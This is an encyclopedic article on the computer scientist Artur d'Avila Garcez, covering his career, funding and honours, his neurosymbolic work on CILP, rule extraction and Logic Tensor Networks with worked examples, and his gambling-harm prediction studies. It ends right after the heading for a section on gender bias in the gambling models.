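# Artur d'Avila Garcez: career, research and public views

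## Education, university posts and present role

Artur d'Avila Garcez is a computer scientist and a professor at City St George's, University of London (called City, University of London until August 2024). His field is neurosymbolic AI, the attempt to combine programs that learn from data with programs that reason by logic. He has worked on it since he was a master's student in Rio de Janeiro in the mid-1990s. He is best known for CILP, a system that turns logic programs into trainable neural networks, and for his part in Logic Tensor Networks, a method that trains a network to satisfy logical formulas. He also co-founded NeSy, a series of research meetings on the subject.

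A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of numerical weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error in its answers and changing the weights slightly to reduce it. Such networks work well on noisy material like photographs and speech, and today's chatbots run on very large ones. But training produces only a long list of numbers, and an engineer who reads the list learns almost nothing about why the network answers as it does.

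A symbolic system applies explicit rules to explicit statements. For example, it can combine the rule "if a pump has no power, it does not run" with the statement "pump 3 has no power" to conclude that pump 3 does not run, and it can print its steps. But somebody has to write the rules, and a gap or an error in them stays until somebody notices it.

Neurosymbolic AI ("neural-symbolic" in older texts) combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. On his research page at City, University of London, Garcez divides the work into three components: representing knowledge in a network and reasoning with it there, changing that knowledge through learning, and extracting knowledge from the trained network. All three depend on what he calls "sound translation algorithms" between networks and logic, where "sound" means that any conclusion drawn from the translation must also follow from the original.

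The neurosymbolic cycle runs these operations in a loop. Suppose a bank is training a network to spot card fraud. Partway through, its engineers extract rules that describe what the network has learned, reason about them, and find that the network treats every foreign purchase as suspect. They correct the rule, put the correction back into the network, train it further, and later extract rules again. The loop is central to Garcez's case for neurosymbolic AI, but the idea was never his alone. Hitzler titled a section of his 2008 St Andrews talk, *Neural-Symbolic Integration*, "The neural-symbolic learning cycle".

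### From Rio de Janeiro to London

Garcez earned an MEng in computing engineering from the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio) in 1993, an MSc in systems engineering and computing from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro in 1996, and a PhD in computing from Imperial College London in 2000, according to his staff profile at City St George's, University of London. His undergraduate project was on the foundations and applications of neural networks. The title of his master's thesis translates as "A neural system for logic programming with inductive learning". Inductive learning means learning general rules from examples. The thesis already combined neural networks and logic, the two halves of his later work.

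The logician Dov Gabbay supervised Garcez's doctoral thesis, *Nonmonotonic Theory Refinement in Artificial Neural Networks*. A logic is nonmonotonic if a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, someone who knows that a shop opens on weekdays concludes that it will open on Monday, then withdraws the conclusion on learning that Monday is a public holiday. Theory refinement means starting from an incomplete or partly wrong set of rules and correcting it with examples. Garcez kept up his Brazilian connections while he was at Imperial. In a 1997 conference paper, *Applying the Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming System to Power System Diagnosis*, d'Avila Garcez, Zaverucha and da Silva credited part of Garcez's support to CAPES, the Brazilian government's agency for graduate education.

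Garcez lists his posts in order on his CV at City, University of London, but dates only the last. He was a research associate at Imperial, then a lecturer, senior lecturer and Reader in Neural-Symbolic Computation at City (a reader ranks just below a professor). He has been a professor since 2015.

No official biography gives the year he joined City, but indirect evidence points to 2002 or 2003. Imperial issued two of his technical reports in 2002, and City issued one in 2003. *Extended theory refinement in knowledge-based neural networks* (Garcez, 2002) still lists Imperial as his institution. Printed affiliations often lag behind job changes, so he may have moved somewhat before City's name began to appear on his work.

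Garcez's employer appears under several names in the literature. It is "City University London" in older papers and "City, University of London" in later ones. Garcez stayed in the same job when that university merged with St George's, University of London. The press office announced in *City, University of London and St George's, University of London merge* that the combined institution would begin operating as City St George's, University of London on 1 August 2024. The university's notice to students, *As of Thursday 1 August 2024 we are now City St George's* (2024), set the public launch for 3 March 2025.

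### Collaborators

Five co-authors recur in Garcez's publication list at City, University of London. His longest partnership is with Gerson Zaverucha of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, who co-wrote a conference paper with him in 1995 and the 1999 journal article about CILP. The university's repository, City Research Online, includes a joint paper of theirs from 2025. Krysia Broda of Imperial College London worked with him between 1998 and 2004, mainly on knowledge extraction, the derivation of rules that describe what a trained network does. Gabbay, his former supervisor, who was later at King's College London, co-wrote both of Garcez's books (2002 and 2009) and published with him from 1998 to 2014. Luis Lamb of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul began working with him in 2002 to bring further kinds of logic into networks, including logics of time and of knowledge, and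 was still writing with him in 2023. Luciano Serafini of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, Italy, developed Logic Tensor Networks with him in papers from 2016 to 2022.

City, University of London's Research Centre for Adaptive Computing Systems and Machine Learning lists Garcez's co-authors Zaverucha, Gabbay, Lamb and Serafini among its external associates and regular visitors. Garcez also co-edited two volumes of essays in Gabbay's honour in 2005 and wrote an essay for Gabbay's eightieth birthday. Garcez's research page lists twenty-six current and former doctoral students. One of them, Chris Child, became a lecturer in the City research centre.

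### Meetings, teaching, a journal and two companies

The first NeSy workshop was a one-day event at IJCAI, a large international AI conference, in Edinburgh on 1 August 2005. Garcez organised it with Jeff Elman of the University of California, San Diego, and Pascal Hitzler, then at the University of Karlsruhe. City published the papers as a technical report, *Proceedings of IJCAI International Workshop on Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (d'Avila Garcez, Elman and Hitzler, 2005).

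The meetings stayed small for a long time. In their report on a 2014 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues wrote that the workshop typically lasted one day and took place at one of the big AI conferences. Garcez's publication list still has it as a workshop in 2023. By 2025 it was a three-day international conference at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Gilpin, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2025) edited the *Proceedings of The 19th International Conference on Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning*. Its four editors include Hitzler but not Garcez, which suggests that the series no longer depends on Garcez to run it. *Industry NeSy2026*, on the industry track of the twentieth conference, gives the place and dates as Lisbon, 1–4 September 2026.

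On his home page at City St George's, University of London, Garcez calls himself founding co-chair of the series and describes it as yearly since 2005, although the 2026 edition was the twentieth in twenty-two years. He is also president of the steering committee of the Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning Association, and he co-organised two Dagstuhl seminars on the subject, in 2014 and 2017.

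At City he was the founding course director of the MSc in Data Science. The course began by 2015 at the latest, since it was new when The Conversation, a news site where academics write for the public, published a biography describing him as a Reader. He then led the university's machine learning research group. By May 2020 the group's work had a more formal base in the Research Centre for Machine Learning. The biography for his public talk *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (d'Avila Garcez, 2020) listed him as the centre's director and as chair of the City Data Science Institute.

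He is editor-in-chief of *Neurosymbolic AI*, the field's dedicated journal, published by IOS Press. Hitzler, who started the workshop with him and Elman, is a founding editor-in-chief.

Garcez's CV lists him as a partner in two companies, Performance Sistemas Ltd. in Rio de Janeiro and Cognitive Intelligence Ltd. in London. He describes himself on his home page as the founder of Cognitive Intelligence.

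### Funding

His research funding has come from charities, public research bodies and companies, and company projects have become more prominent in recent years. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, gave him a two-year grant for neural-symbolic integration (2002–2004), the Daiwa Foundation made an award in 2006, and the Royal Society paid for conference travel in six years between 2002 and 2010.

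The European Union funded BioGrid (2003–2004), on which Garcez was principal investigator, and later a project on data-based support for healthy and independent living at home (2019–2023). In Britain, two research councils and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, funded a project with the gambling-software firm BetBuddy on consumer protection. Innovate UK also supported an investment analytics platform in 2020–2021.

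Companies that have funded Garcez's work include Kindred, an online gambling operator, for work on compliance and fraud (2018–2021); Intel, for the safety validation and explanation of autonomous vehicles (2019–2023); and Fujitsu Research, for work on trust and accountability (2021–2025). On his home page, Garcez gives no amounts for this funding and, for the later projects, does not distinguish those he led from those on which he was a co-investigator. The gambling connection matters most for judging his research, because an operator and a software supplier both had a commercial interest in the area he was studying.

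### Honours and editorships

Garcez is a Fellow of the British Computer Society, the professional body for computing in the United Kingdom, and of the Higher Education Academy, which recognises university teaching. His home page lists both fellowships, but his staff profile lists only the first. Both are professional grades rather than prizes for a particular discovery, and neither page lists such a prize.

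His biographies list these fellowships alongside other entries that are not honours. He is a member of several societies, including the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the engineers' institute IEEE. His CV also lists a visiting research fellowship at King's College London, which is an academic appointment. Marquis Who's Who, a commercial publisher of biographical directories, has listed him in two of its volumes.

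Editorships are stronger evidence of standing, because editors are trusted to judge other people's research. Besides *Neurosymbolic AI*, Garcez edits for *Machine Learning* and for the *Journal of Logic and Computation*, where he and the computer scientist Leslie Valiant cover reasoning and learning. He is on the editorial board of the *Journal of AI Research*, and from 2019 to 2023 he was an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*. It is unusual to edit for both logic and neural network journals.

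### Posts in late 2026

His home page lists his professorship, the presidency of the NeSy association's steering committee and the editorship of *Neurosymbolic AI* as current. It is unclear whether he still directs the machine learning centre. As of August 2026, the university's staff profile lists him as "Director of the Research Centre for Machine Learning", but it places the centre at "City, University of London", a name the institution gave up two years earlier. An April 2024 version of the profile, from before the merger, has the same wording, which seems not to have been revised since.

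Garcez's home page, which is more up to date in other respects, uses the past tense for his role as founding course director of the MSc. The same sentence also lists his directorships of the machine learning centre and the Data Science Institute, so all three could be former posts, though the wording is ambiguous.

On 24 November 2025 the School of Science and Technology opened a new Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, with Tillman Weyde, a long-standing colleague and co-author of Garcez, as interim director. City St George's' *Artificial Intelligence Research Centre Launch Event* (2025) lists Garcez among the centre's senior researchers, with a short talk on neurosymbolic AI. He has therefore probably stopped directing a centre, but no public notice gives an end date for his earlier post or explains how the old centre relates to the new one.

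He remains active in the new centre. In February 2026 he appeared on the podcast *Tech Talks Daily* to discuss why AI systems struggle to explain their decisions, and in March he gave a talk on the foundations of neurosymbolic AI at a scientific forum near Stockholm (City St George's, *News and Announcements*, 2026).

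## Theoretical work: translating between logic and neural networks

Most of what Garcez and his co-authors have proved concerns translating rules into neural networks and trained networks back into rules. The proofs about inserted rules hold for a network before training. Training changes the weights on which those proofs depend, so extending the theorems to trained networks requires further argument.

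### From rules to a network

The best-known result is CILP, which Garcez and Zaverucha (1999) presented in *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system*. CILP starts from a propositional logic program, a list of rules such as "A if B and C" in which each letter stands for a whole statement. In such a program, "not D" means the rules give no way to establish D.

Hölldobler and Kalinke had already published a way to translate logic programs into neural networks in 1994, according to *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, and their networks also settled into a state corresponding to a model of the program (an assignment of true and false that satisfies its rules). But their units could only be on or off. Backpropagation, the standard training procedure, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error, and a tiny change usually has no effect on whether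 such a unit is on or off. CILP's units respond smoothly, so the network that runs the program can also learn from examples.

d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay (2009) give the full construction in *Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Reasoning*. The network has an input unit for each statement that appears as a condition, a hidden unit for each rule and an output unit for each conclusion. Activations run from −1 to 1. The designer picks a cut-off, Amin: a statement is true if its unit is above Amin and false if its unit is below −Amin. A link from a plain condition gets the weight W, a link from a negated condition gets −W, and every link from a hidden unit to its conclusion gets W.

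Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold θ and squashes the result x into the range −1 to 1 with the function h(x) = 2/(1 + e^(−x)) − 1. The thresholds are:

- for the hidden unit of a rule with k conditions, θ = (1 + Amin)(k − 1)W/2
- for the output unit of a conclusion that μ rules share, θ = (1 + Amin)(1 − μ)W/2

The first threshold rises with the number of conditions, so a hidden unit activates only when all its conditions hold, as in logical AND. The second falls as more rules share a conclusion, so one active rule is enough to activate the output, as in logical OR.

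In the program "A if B and C; A if not D", the longest rule has two conditions, and two rules share the conclusion A. Amin must therefore exceed 1/3. If it is set to 0.5, W must be at least 4.39. With W = 5, the hidden thresholds are 3.75 for the first rule and 0 for the second, and the output threshold is −3.75.

If B, C and D are all true, all three inputs are 1. The first hidden unit then receives 5 + 5 − 3.75 = 6.25, which h turns into 0.996. The second receives −5, which becomes −0.987. The output unit receives 5 × 0.996 − 5 × 0.987 + 3.75, or about 3.80, and its activation is 0.96, so A is true by the first rule alone.

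If C becomes false and B and D stay true, the first hidden unit receives 5 − 5 − 3.75 = −3.75 and outputs −0.954, while the second stays at −0.987. The output unit then receives about −5.95 and outputs −0.99, so A is false.

The lower limit on W matters when the inputs are only just true. If B and C are both at 0.5, the first hidden unit receives 1.25 and reaches 0.55, which is above the cut-off. With W = 4 and the threshold recalculated to match, it would reach only 0.46, and the network would miss a conclusion that the program supports.

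One pass through the network performs one round of inference. For longer chains of inference, CILP rounds each output to 1 or −1, feeds it back to the input unit for the same statement, and runs the network again. If the example also includes the rule "E if A" and every statement starts as false, the first pass makes A true, because nothing establishes D. The second pass makes E true, and the third changes nothing.

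The network has then reached the program's stable model, {A, E}. A stable model is a set of statements such that, if they are true and all others are false, the rules yield exactly that set without circular reasoning. Some programs have none; a network built from the single rule "A if not A", for example, would switch A on and off for ever. The convergence result therefore covers only programs that d'Avila Garcez and colleagues call well behaved.

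### What survives training

To train a CILP network, its designer adds any extra units the data require, connects them with links of weight zero, changes all the weights slightly at random and then runs backpropagation. CILP did well in tests, but the theorem does not explain why, because it does not apply to the weights after the first training step.

In the worked example, training could change a rule by reducing the weight from B to the first hidden unit from 5 to 0. When C is true, that unit would then receive 5 − 3.75 = 1.25 and reach 0.55 whether or not B is true. With D true and B false, A would come out at 0.66. Training would have replaced "A if B and C" with "A if C" without anyone editing a rule.

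Smaller changes can leave a unit between −0.5 and 0.5, a band that the original construction rules out. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues recommend reading such values as a third truth value, "unknown". In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) describe a larger problem. They write that inserted knowledge may disappear as training continues, and that there is no mathematical guarantee that useful rules will survive. This is one reason the field has moved towards methods such as Logic Tensor Networks, which include agreement with the rules in the training objective.

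### From a network back to rules

If training can rewrite the rules, engineers need a way to read the new ones. Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) offered a method in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* and proved it sound, meaning that if the extracted rules lead to A for some input, the network also gives A for that input. A sound rule can still be false about the world. For example, a network that has wrongly learned to diagnose pneumonia from any cough yields the sound rule "pneumonia if cough".

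The simplest way to extract rules from a neural network is to try every combination of inputs and record the answers. With 20 true-or-false inputs that takes about a million runs, and with 40 it takes more than a trillion. Garcez and colleagues reduced the search by putting the input combinations in a partial order, so that one answer can determine many others. Suppose having savings can only make a loan network more likely to approve an applicant. If the network approves applicants who have a job but no savings, it must also approve those who have both, so there is no need to test the second case. Simplification rules then shorten the list of extracted rules.

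This works directly on networks they call regular, where such an ordering holds throughout. For these the method is also complete, meaning the rules capture everything the network computes on such inputs. Trained networks in general are not regular, so the method splits them into regular subnetworks, extracts rules from each and combines the results. The combined rules are still sound, but the completeness proof covers only regular networks.

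Soundness guarantees little without completeness. An empty list of rules, for example, is sound because it never contradicts the network. Researchers therefore also measure fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. If they agree on 970 of 1,000 inputs, fidelity is 97%, even if both are wrong on 200 of them. Garcez and colleagues reported that very high fidelity was achievable on textbook examples and real-world problems. This experimental result applies only to the inputs they tried, whereas the soundness proof covers all inputs.

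### Two books, and more kinds of logic

d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2002) brought the two directions together in *Neural-Symbolic Learning Systems*. Its first part covers the refinement of rules by training and its second covers extraction. A third part deals with revision, or what to do when the knowledge in a network is inconsistent.

The book also extends CILP to a second kind of negation, called explicit negation. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, illustrated the need for it with a school bus that may cross a railway line if no train is coming. Under the ordinary "not" of logic programs, the bus crosses whenever the database doesn't mention a train, which is dangerous if the database is incomplete. With explicit negation, the bus waits until the system has established that there is no train. CILP can represent this by giving "no train" its own unit.

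The 2009 book, written with Lamb and Gabbay, extended the work from single networks to groups of networks, and from ordinary logic programs to logics of possibility, time and knowledge. It also has chapters on argumentation, relations between objects, and probability. Modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, is the clearest example of the method. It uses a set of linked "possible worlds". A statement is possible in a world if it holds in at least one linked world, and necessary if it holds in all of them.

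d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay describe the construction in *A Connectionist Inductive Learning System for Modal Logic Programming*. They build one CILP network for each world and then connect the networks. Their example has three worlds and uses bare letters, but it is easier to follow as a story. Let world 1 be today, and let worlds 2 and 3 be two ways that tomorrow could turn out. Today's rules are "if a storm is possible, raise the alarm" and "if the alarm is raised, the harbour is necessarily closed". World 2 contains a storm.

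The storm unit in network 2 switches on "a storm is possible" in network 1, through a hidden unit that acts as OR across the linked worlds. Network 1 applies its two rules and derives that the harbour is necessarily closed. Links from that conclusion switch on "the harbour is closed" in networks 2 and 3, so the harbour is closed tomorrow even in the version without a storm, as the rules require. Moments in time can replace possible worlds, and the book uses this to handle puzzles in which people work out what others know as time passes.

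d'Avila Garcez and colleagues proved that such a group of networks can carry out the inferences of any program of this type. The designer supplies the links between worlds, however. There is also an arbitrary step in the method: if a rule concludes only that something is possible, the algorithm picks one linked world in which to make it true, and different picks can lead to different results.

### Fibring

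In 2004, Garcez and Gabbay adapted fibring, a method from Gabbay's work on combining logics, to neural networks. It combines networks more closely than connecting them side by side, because the activity of one network sets the weights of another, whose output then goes back into the first. For example, fibred networks can square a number x, however large it is. The first network receives x and sets a weight in the second to x, and the second multiplies its own input x by that weight to give x². Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues explain in *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017) that fibred networks can approximate any polynomial over an unlimited range, which makes them more expressive than standard feedforward networks.

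Fibred networks took their name and inspiration from fibred logics, but for two decades nobody proved that the two match. El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, including Garcez, proved it in *From Neural Networks to Logical Theories* (2025). Each possible world in their logic corresponds to a list of numbers inside the network, and two worlds are linked when the rest of the network would give the same output for both. A formula in the combined logic is true exactly when the network's output is positive.

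They apply the result to graph neural networks, which process data made up of linked items, and to Transformer encoders, a family of networks common in language processing. This brings Garcez's theory closer to the systems people now use, but the result is "non-uniform", meaning the matching formula can depend on the input. A uniform result would give one formula for a whole network that holds for every input, which is what an engineer would want to read or verify. Other researchers have uniform results for several classes of graph network, but El Harzli and colleagues only speculate that fibring could lead to them for Transformers.

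Their construction is also far from a practical extraction method, although it is acceptable as a proof of existence. To build the matching set of worlds, the proof runs the network on every possible combination of true-or-false inputs, which means over a billion runs for 30 inputs. Besold and colleagues had made a similar complaint about earlier equivalence results between logic and networks, almost all of which proved that a translation exists without providing a way to find it.

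### A common definition of "encoding"

By this time the field had many translation methods but no agreed account of what they had in common. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022) proposed such an account in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*. In their framework, a mapping gives each state of the network a meaning, such as "A is true and B is false". The network runs until it settles, and the meanings of the states where it settles are combined. The network encodes a set of statements if the result is exactly the models of that set, meaning the interpretations that make all its statements true.

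Their simplest example encodes the rules "C if A" and "C if B" and the fact "A". Suppose the network starts in the wrong state, with A false and B and C true. After one update, A is true, B is false, and C is temporarily false because the signal from A has not yet passed through the hidden unit. After the second update, C is true again and the state stops changing. This final state represents "A and C are true, B is false", which is what the program implies. CILP fits the definition, and so do methods that look very different.

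One such method uses energy, a number assigned to each state of some networks with symmetric connections. These networks move towards states with low energy. D'Avila Garcez and Odense describe a classic result of Pinkas, who showed that one class of them, Hopfield networks, is equivalent to penalty logic. In penalty logic, each statement has a weight, and the best interpretation is the one whose violated statements have the lowest total weight. If "A" has weight 3 and "not A" has weight 1, the best interpretation makes A true, with a penalty of 1 for violating "not A". The equivalence holds for any network weights, so unlike CILP's guarantee, it still holds after training, though the rules themselves may change as the network learns.

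In 2025 work with Son Tran and Edjard Mota, Garcez applied the energy approach to propositional logic in restricted Boltzmann machines. These networks have one visible and one hidden layer, and their units switch on and off at random, with low-energy states more likely. A single hidden unit is enough to represent the formula "A and not B". Let a, b and h be 1 when A, B and the hidden unit are on and 0 otherwise, and set the energy to −h(a − b − 0.5). The energy reaches its minimum of −0.5 only when A is true, B is false and the hidden unit is on. A formula that can be true in several ways needs more hidden units. Finding the lowest energy for a large formula can still take impractically long.

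A common definition also exposes a weakness in the idea of encoding. d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that any set of statements can trivially be represented in a neural network if the mapping is unrestricted. So a proof that a network encodes some rules is informative only if the mapping is reasonable, which for them means that it must fit the data the network is learning from. They concede that the field has no general conditions to ensure this.

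### McCarthy's objection

McCarthy's school bus example helped Garcez's case, but McCarthy also made one of the most lasting objections to it. In 1988 he complained that neural networks had a "propositional fixation", meaning that they could handle whole statements such as "Ann is Bob's parent", but not general rules about any X, Y and Z, which need first-order logic.

CILP is open to this objection. Consider the rule "X is Z's grandparent if X is Y's parent and Y is Z's parent". A person can apply it to people they have never heard of. CILP needs a separate unit for every statement and every instance of the rule, so 1,000 people would require a million units for the possible statements about parents and a billion hidden units for the instances of the rule. If a rule's variables range over all whole numbers, no finite network of this kind can represent it.

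Practical problems involve finitely many objects, so the general rule can in principle be written out as a long list of propositional ones. But the network would still need the billion hidden units, and the list would lack the main attraction of a general rule, which is that it covers new cases without any change.

A second reply is approximation. Other researchers have proved that, for one class of first-order programs, a three-layer network can approximate the correct inferences as closely as one likes, and later work trained networks of this general type on examples. Garcez's own early reply used modal logic. Because "necessarily" works like "for all" and "possibly" like "there is", he and his colleagues presented their linked networks as a contribution to representing such general statements. However, these networks cover a fixed, finite set of worlds, and each network is still propositional.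 Garcez also tried to learn relations directly, in a chapter of the 2009 book and with Guillame-Bert and Broda in *First order Logic Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*. Logic Tensor Networks later took a different approach, representing objects as lists of numbers and treating truth as a matter of degree.

The most effective reply to McCarthy's wording comes from newer network designs. D'Avila Garcez and Odense list published equivalences between a class of graph networks and a fragment of first-order logic with counting, and between Transformers and a first-order logic that can also express "most". Neural networks are therefore not inherently limited to propositional logic. But, as d'Avila Garcez and Odense note, a proof that two classes match does not necessarily provide a way to translate a particular network. D'Avila Garcez's original programme had the larger aim of inserting general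 rules into a network, improving them by training and reading them back with a guarantee. CILP and the 2001 extraction method come close to that for propositional rules, but they don't guarantee that the inserted rules survive training. None of these replies provides the whole sequence for first-order rules.

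## Experiments and applications: Logic Tensor Networks, gambling and radiology

CILP's first tests date from the 1990s. In their 1999 article, Garcez and Zaverucha used it to find promoters (the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to copy a gene) and the boundaries between the parts of a gene that the cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. They reported that, when all systems had the same background knowledge, CILP compared well with the main neural, symbolic and hybrid systems of the time. Their 1997 paper with da Silva used it to diagnose faults in a power system.

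These problems suit a propositional system because a fixed list of statements, such as "the letter at position 12 is T" or "alarm 7 is on", can describe every case. Photographs pose the kind of problem McCarthy had in mind, because they may show objects that nobody listed in advance.

### How a Logic Tensor Network works

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016) introduced a method for such problems in *Logic Tensor Networks*. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) described it in full in a paper with the same title, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2022.

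In a Logic Tensor Network (LTN), each object is represented by a vector, a list of numbers such as the pixel values of a picture. If no measurements exist, the numbers can be learned during training. A predicate such as "is a cat" is a neural network that takes the vector and outputs a truth value between 0 and 1. The same network can be applied to objects that weren't in the training data, so adding a new cat doesn't require new units, whereas in CILP it would.

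Each logical connective becomes an arithmetic formula. "Not a" is 1 − a, "a and b" is ab, and "if a then b" is 1 − a + ab. If the networks give an object 0.9 for "cat" and 0.4 for "animal", the rule "every cat is an animal" has a truth value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46 for that object. For a second object with values of 0.2 and 0.5, the rule's truth value is 0.90, mainly because that object is probably not a cat.

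To work out "for all", LTN takes the amount by which each value falls short of 1, here 0.54 and 0.10, and computes

1 − ((0.54^p + 0.10^p)/2)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the result is the plain average, 0.68. It falls to about 0.61 with p = 2 and 0.52 with p = 6. As p grows, the result approaches the lowest value, 0.46, so a larger p gives a few exceptions more weight. An early version of LTN took the lowest value, so a single tailless cat would falsify "every cat has a tail".

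Training changes the weights to raise the combined truth of all the formulas, which include labelled examples such as "Felix is a cat". If training raises "animal" for the first object from 0.4 to 0.8, the rule's value for that object rises from 0.46 to 0.82. Lowering "cat" from 0.9 to 0.3 instead would also give 0.82, and the rule does not determine which correction is right. Without labels or other rules to prevent it, a network could satisfy the rule perfectly by classifying nothing as a cat.

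LTN therefore treats rules as preferences to be balanced against the data. Both papers use an example with fourteen people, in which the rules include "smoking causes cancer" but two of the recorded smokers don't have cancer. Badreddine and colleagues found that the trained network inferred cancer for smokers in a second group, for whom it had no health records. It also slightly altered the recorded facts about the two healthy smokers to fit the rules. Tolerating contradictions helps with messy data, but it also lets a wrong rule weaken a correct fact.

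Logical inference is less reliable in Logic Tensor Networks than in CILP. "A or B" does not imply A, since B alone could be true. But when Badreddine and colleagues trained a network to satisfy "A or B", starting with both values at 0, all ten runs made both statements true. Anyone who checked only those results would wrongly conclude that A follows. To avoid this error, the researchers searched directly for a counterexample, with "A or B" true and A false, and found one. However, the search uses the same kind of step-by-step optimisation as training and can get stuck, so failing to find a counterexample does not prove that a conclusion follows.

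### Images and handwritten digits

The method's first substantial test, in *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation* (Donadello, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2017), used 10,103 photographs in which people had drawn boxes around 20 kinds of whole object and 39 kinds of part. The system had to name the object in each box and decide whether one object was part of another. Its rules stated, for example, which parts a cat can have, and that a whole object is never part of another whole object.

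Fast R-CNN, a leading object detector of the time, scored each box for every kind of object. LTN represented the box as a vector of those scores and the box's position, rather than working from raw pixels. The measure of performance was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect system. Of the three groups of objects, LTN improved on Fast R-CNN alone only for indoor objects, scoring 0.800 against 0.756. Fast R-CNN was ahead by 0.05 for animals and 0.037 for vehicles.

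On the part-of task, LTN scored 0.598, against 0.172 for a simple hand-written formula based on how much of one box lay inside the other. The formula's simplicity makes this wider gap less impressive.

The test with corrupted labels is more informative because it compares two LTNs that differ only in whether they have the rules. Donadello and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10, 20, 30 and then 40% of the training boxes, and flipped the same share of the part-of labels. Both networks got worse as the errors increased, but the one without rules got worse faster. One would expect this if the rules help to outweigh bad labels. For example, a cat's tail mislabelled as a wheel conflicts with the rules about which parts a cat can have.

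Donadello and Serafini continued this work in *Compensating Supervision Incompleteness with Prior Knowledge in Semantic Image Interpretation* (2019), which uses rules to help make up for missing labels. Newer detectors have long outperformed Fast R-CNN, so the 2017 scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison with and without rules remains more relevant.

The clearest results in the full LTN paper come from an addition task. The system receives two pictures of handwritten digits and must output their sum. The training data gives only the sum, not the digit in each picture. LTN also has a formula which states that the two digits add up to that sum. If the sum is 3, for example, the digits must be 0 and 3 or 1 and 2, in either order. The paper compares LTN with an ordinary image network, which had to choose among all possible sums without that knowledge, and with DeepProbLog,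 an earlier system that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. A harder version of the task used two-digit numbers. The table gives percentage accuracy on new pictures.

| System | One-digit, 30,000 examples | One-digit, 3,000 examples | Two-digit, 15,000 examples | Two-digit, 1,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.95 | 70.59 | 47.19 | 2.07 |
| LTN | 98.04 | 93.49 | 95.37 | 88.21 |
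| DeepProbLog | 97.20 | 92.18 | 95.16 | 87.21 |

Building in knowledge of addition helps most when training is limited to 1,500 two-digit examples, because an ordinary network has to learn the 199 possible answers as if they were unrelated. The benefit is small when examples are plentiful and the sums are simple.

LTN's lead over DeepProbLog, at most 1.3 points, is weak evidence that LTN performs better. About one LTN run in five got stuck at the start, so Badreddine and colleagues averaged the best 10 of 15 runs for both LTN and the ordinary network, but they took DeepProbLog's figures from its own paper.

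### Predicting gambling harm

The gambling research began with the question of whether an operator can recognise customers who may be coming to harm. Its stand-in for harm was self-exclusion, in which gamblers ask an operator to block their accounts. *Predicting Online Gambling Self-Exclusion*, published in 2016 by Percy, Franca and colleagues, compared four standard methods on records from 845 online gamblers, 176 of whom had excluded themselves. Two of the four authors, Simo Dragicevic and Chris Percy, were the founder and the lead researcher of BetBuddy, which sold this kind of analysis. Garcez was the senior academic.

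The methods used 33 variables, including age, how often a person gambled and how much their bets varied in size. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, classified 87% of gamblers correctly. Bayesian networks reached 86%, neural networks 77% and logistic regression 72%. Putting everyone in the larger group would have been correct for 52%.

These figures need careful reading because many of the self-excluders were artificial. Real self-excluders were a minority, so the researchers blended their records to create 440 more, which raised the number of self-excluders to 616 and the total from 845 gamblers to 1,285. The 52% baseline equals 669 out of 1,285, which indicates that the test groups also contained artificial gamblers. A blend of records from the training data is easier for the model to classify than the record of a new person.

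No method scored above 80% on the original data, where labelling everyone a non-excluder would score 79%. Random forests identified only 21% of the self-excluders. On a public data set from an earlier study, the same four methods scored 64–70% after the data was balanced.

Even if the 87% accuracy held in practice, most alerts would be false, because fewer than 1% of the operators' customers excluded themselves. If 100 out of 10,000 customers were future self-excluders, a model that classified 87% of each group correctly would flag 87 self-excluders and 1,287 other people. Percy and colleagues warned operators against drawing firm conclusions about individuals. They also cite a study in which only 76% of self-excluders were problem or pathological gamblers, so self-exclusion is an imperfect sign of harm.

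None of the four methods is neurosymbolic, but the next step, explaining the predictions, drew on Garcez's speciality. In *The Need for Knowledge Extraction*, Percy, Garcez and colleagues (2016) applied a variant of TREPAN, an older extraction algorithm, to a neural network trained on gambling data. TREPAN runs many cases through the network and builds a decision tree that approximately reproduces its outputs. A branch of such a tree might read "if the customer gambles on most days and the size of the bets varies widely, flag the account". The variant produced compact, readable rules, which the industry and public officials had said they needed.

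Such a rule explains why the model flags a customer, but not why the customer gambles. The neural network was ten points less accurate than the random forest in the earlier comparison, so at first the researchers were explaining one of the weaker models. They later applied TREPAN to random forests too. *Understanding the Risk Profile of Gambling* (2019), by Dragicevic, Garcez and two co-authors, distinguishes explanations of a whole model, like TREPAN's, from explanations of single predictions, which an operator needs when it has to justify one customer's alert.

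### Gender bias in the gambling models

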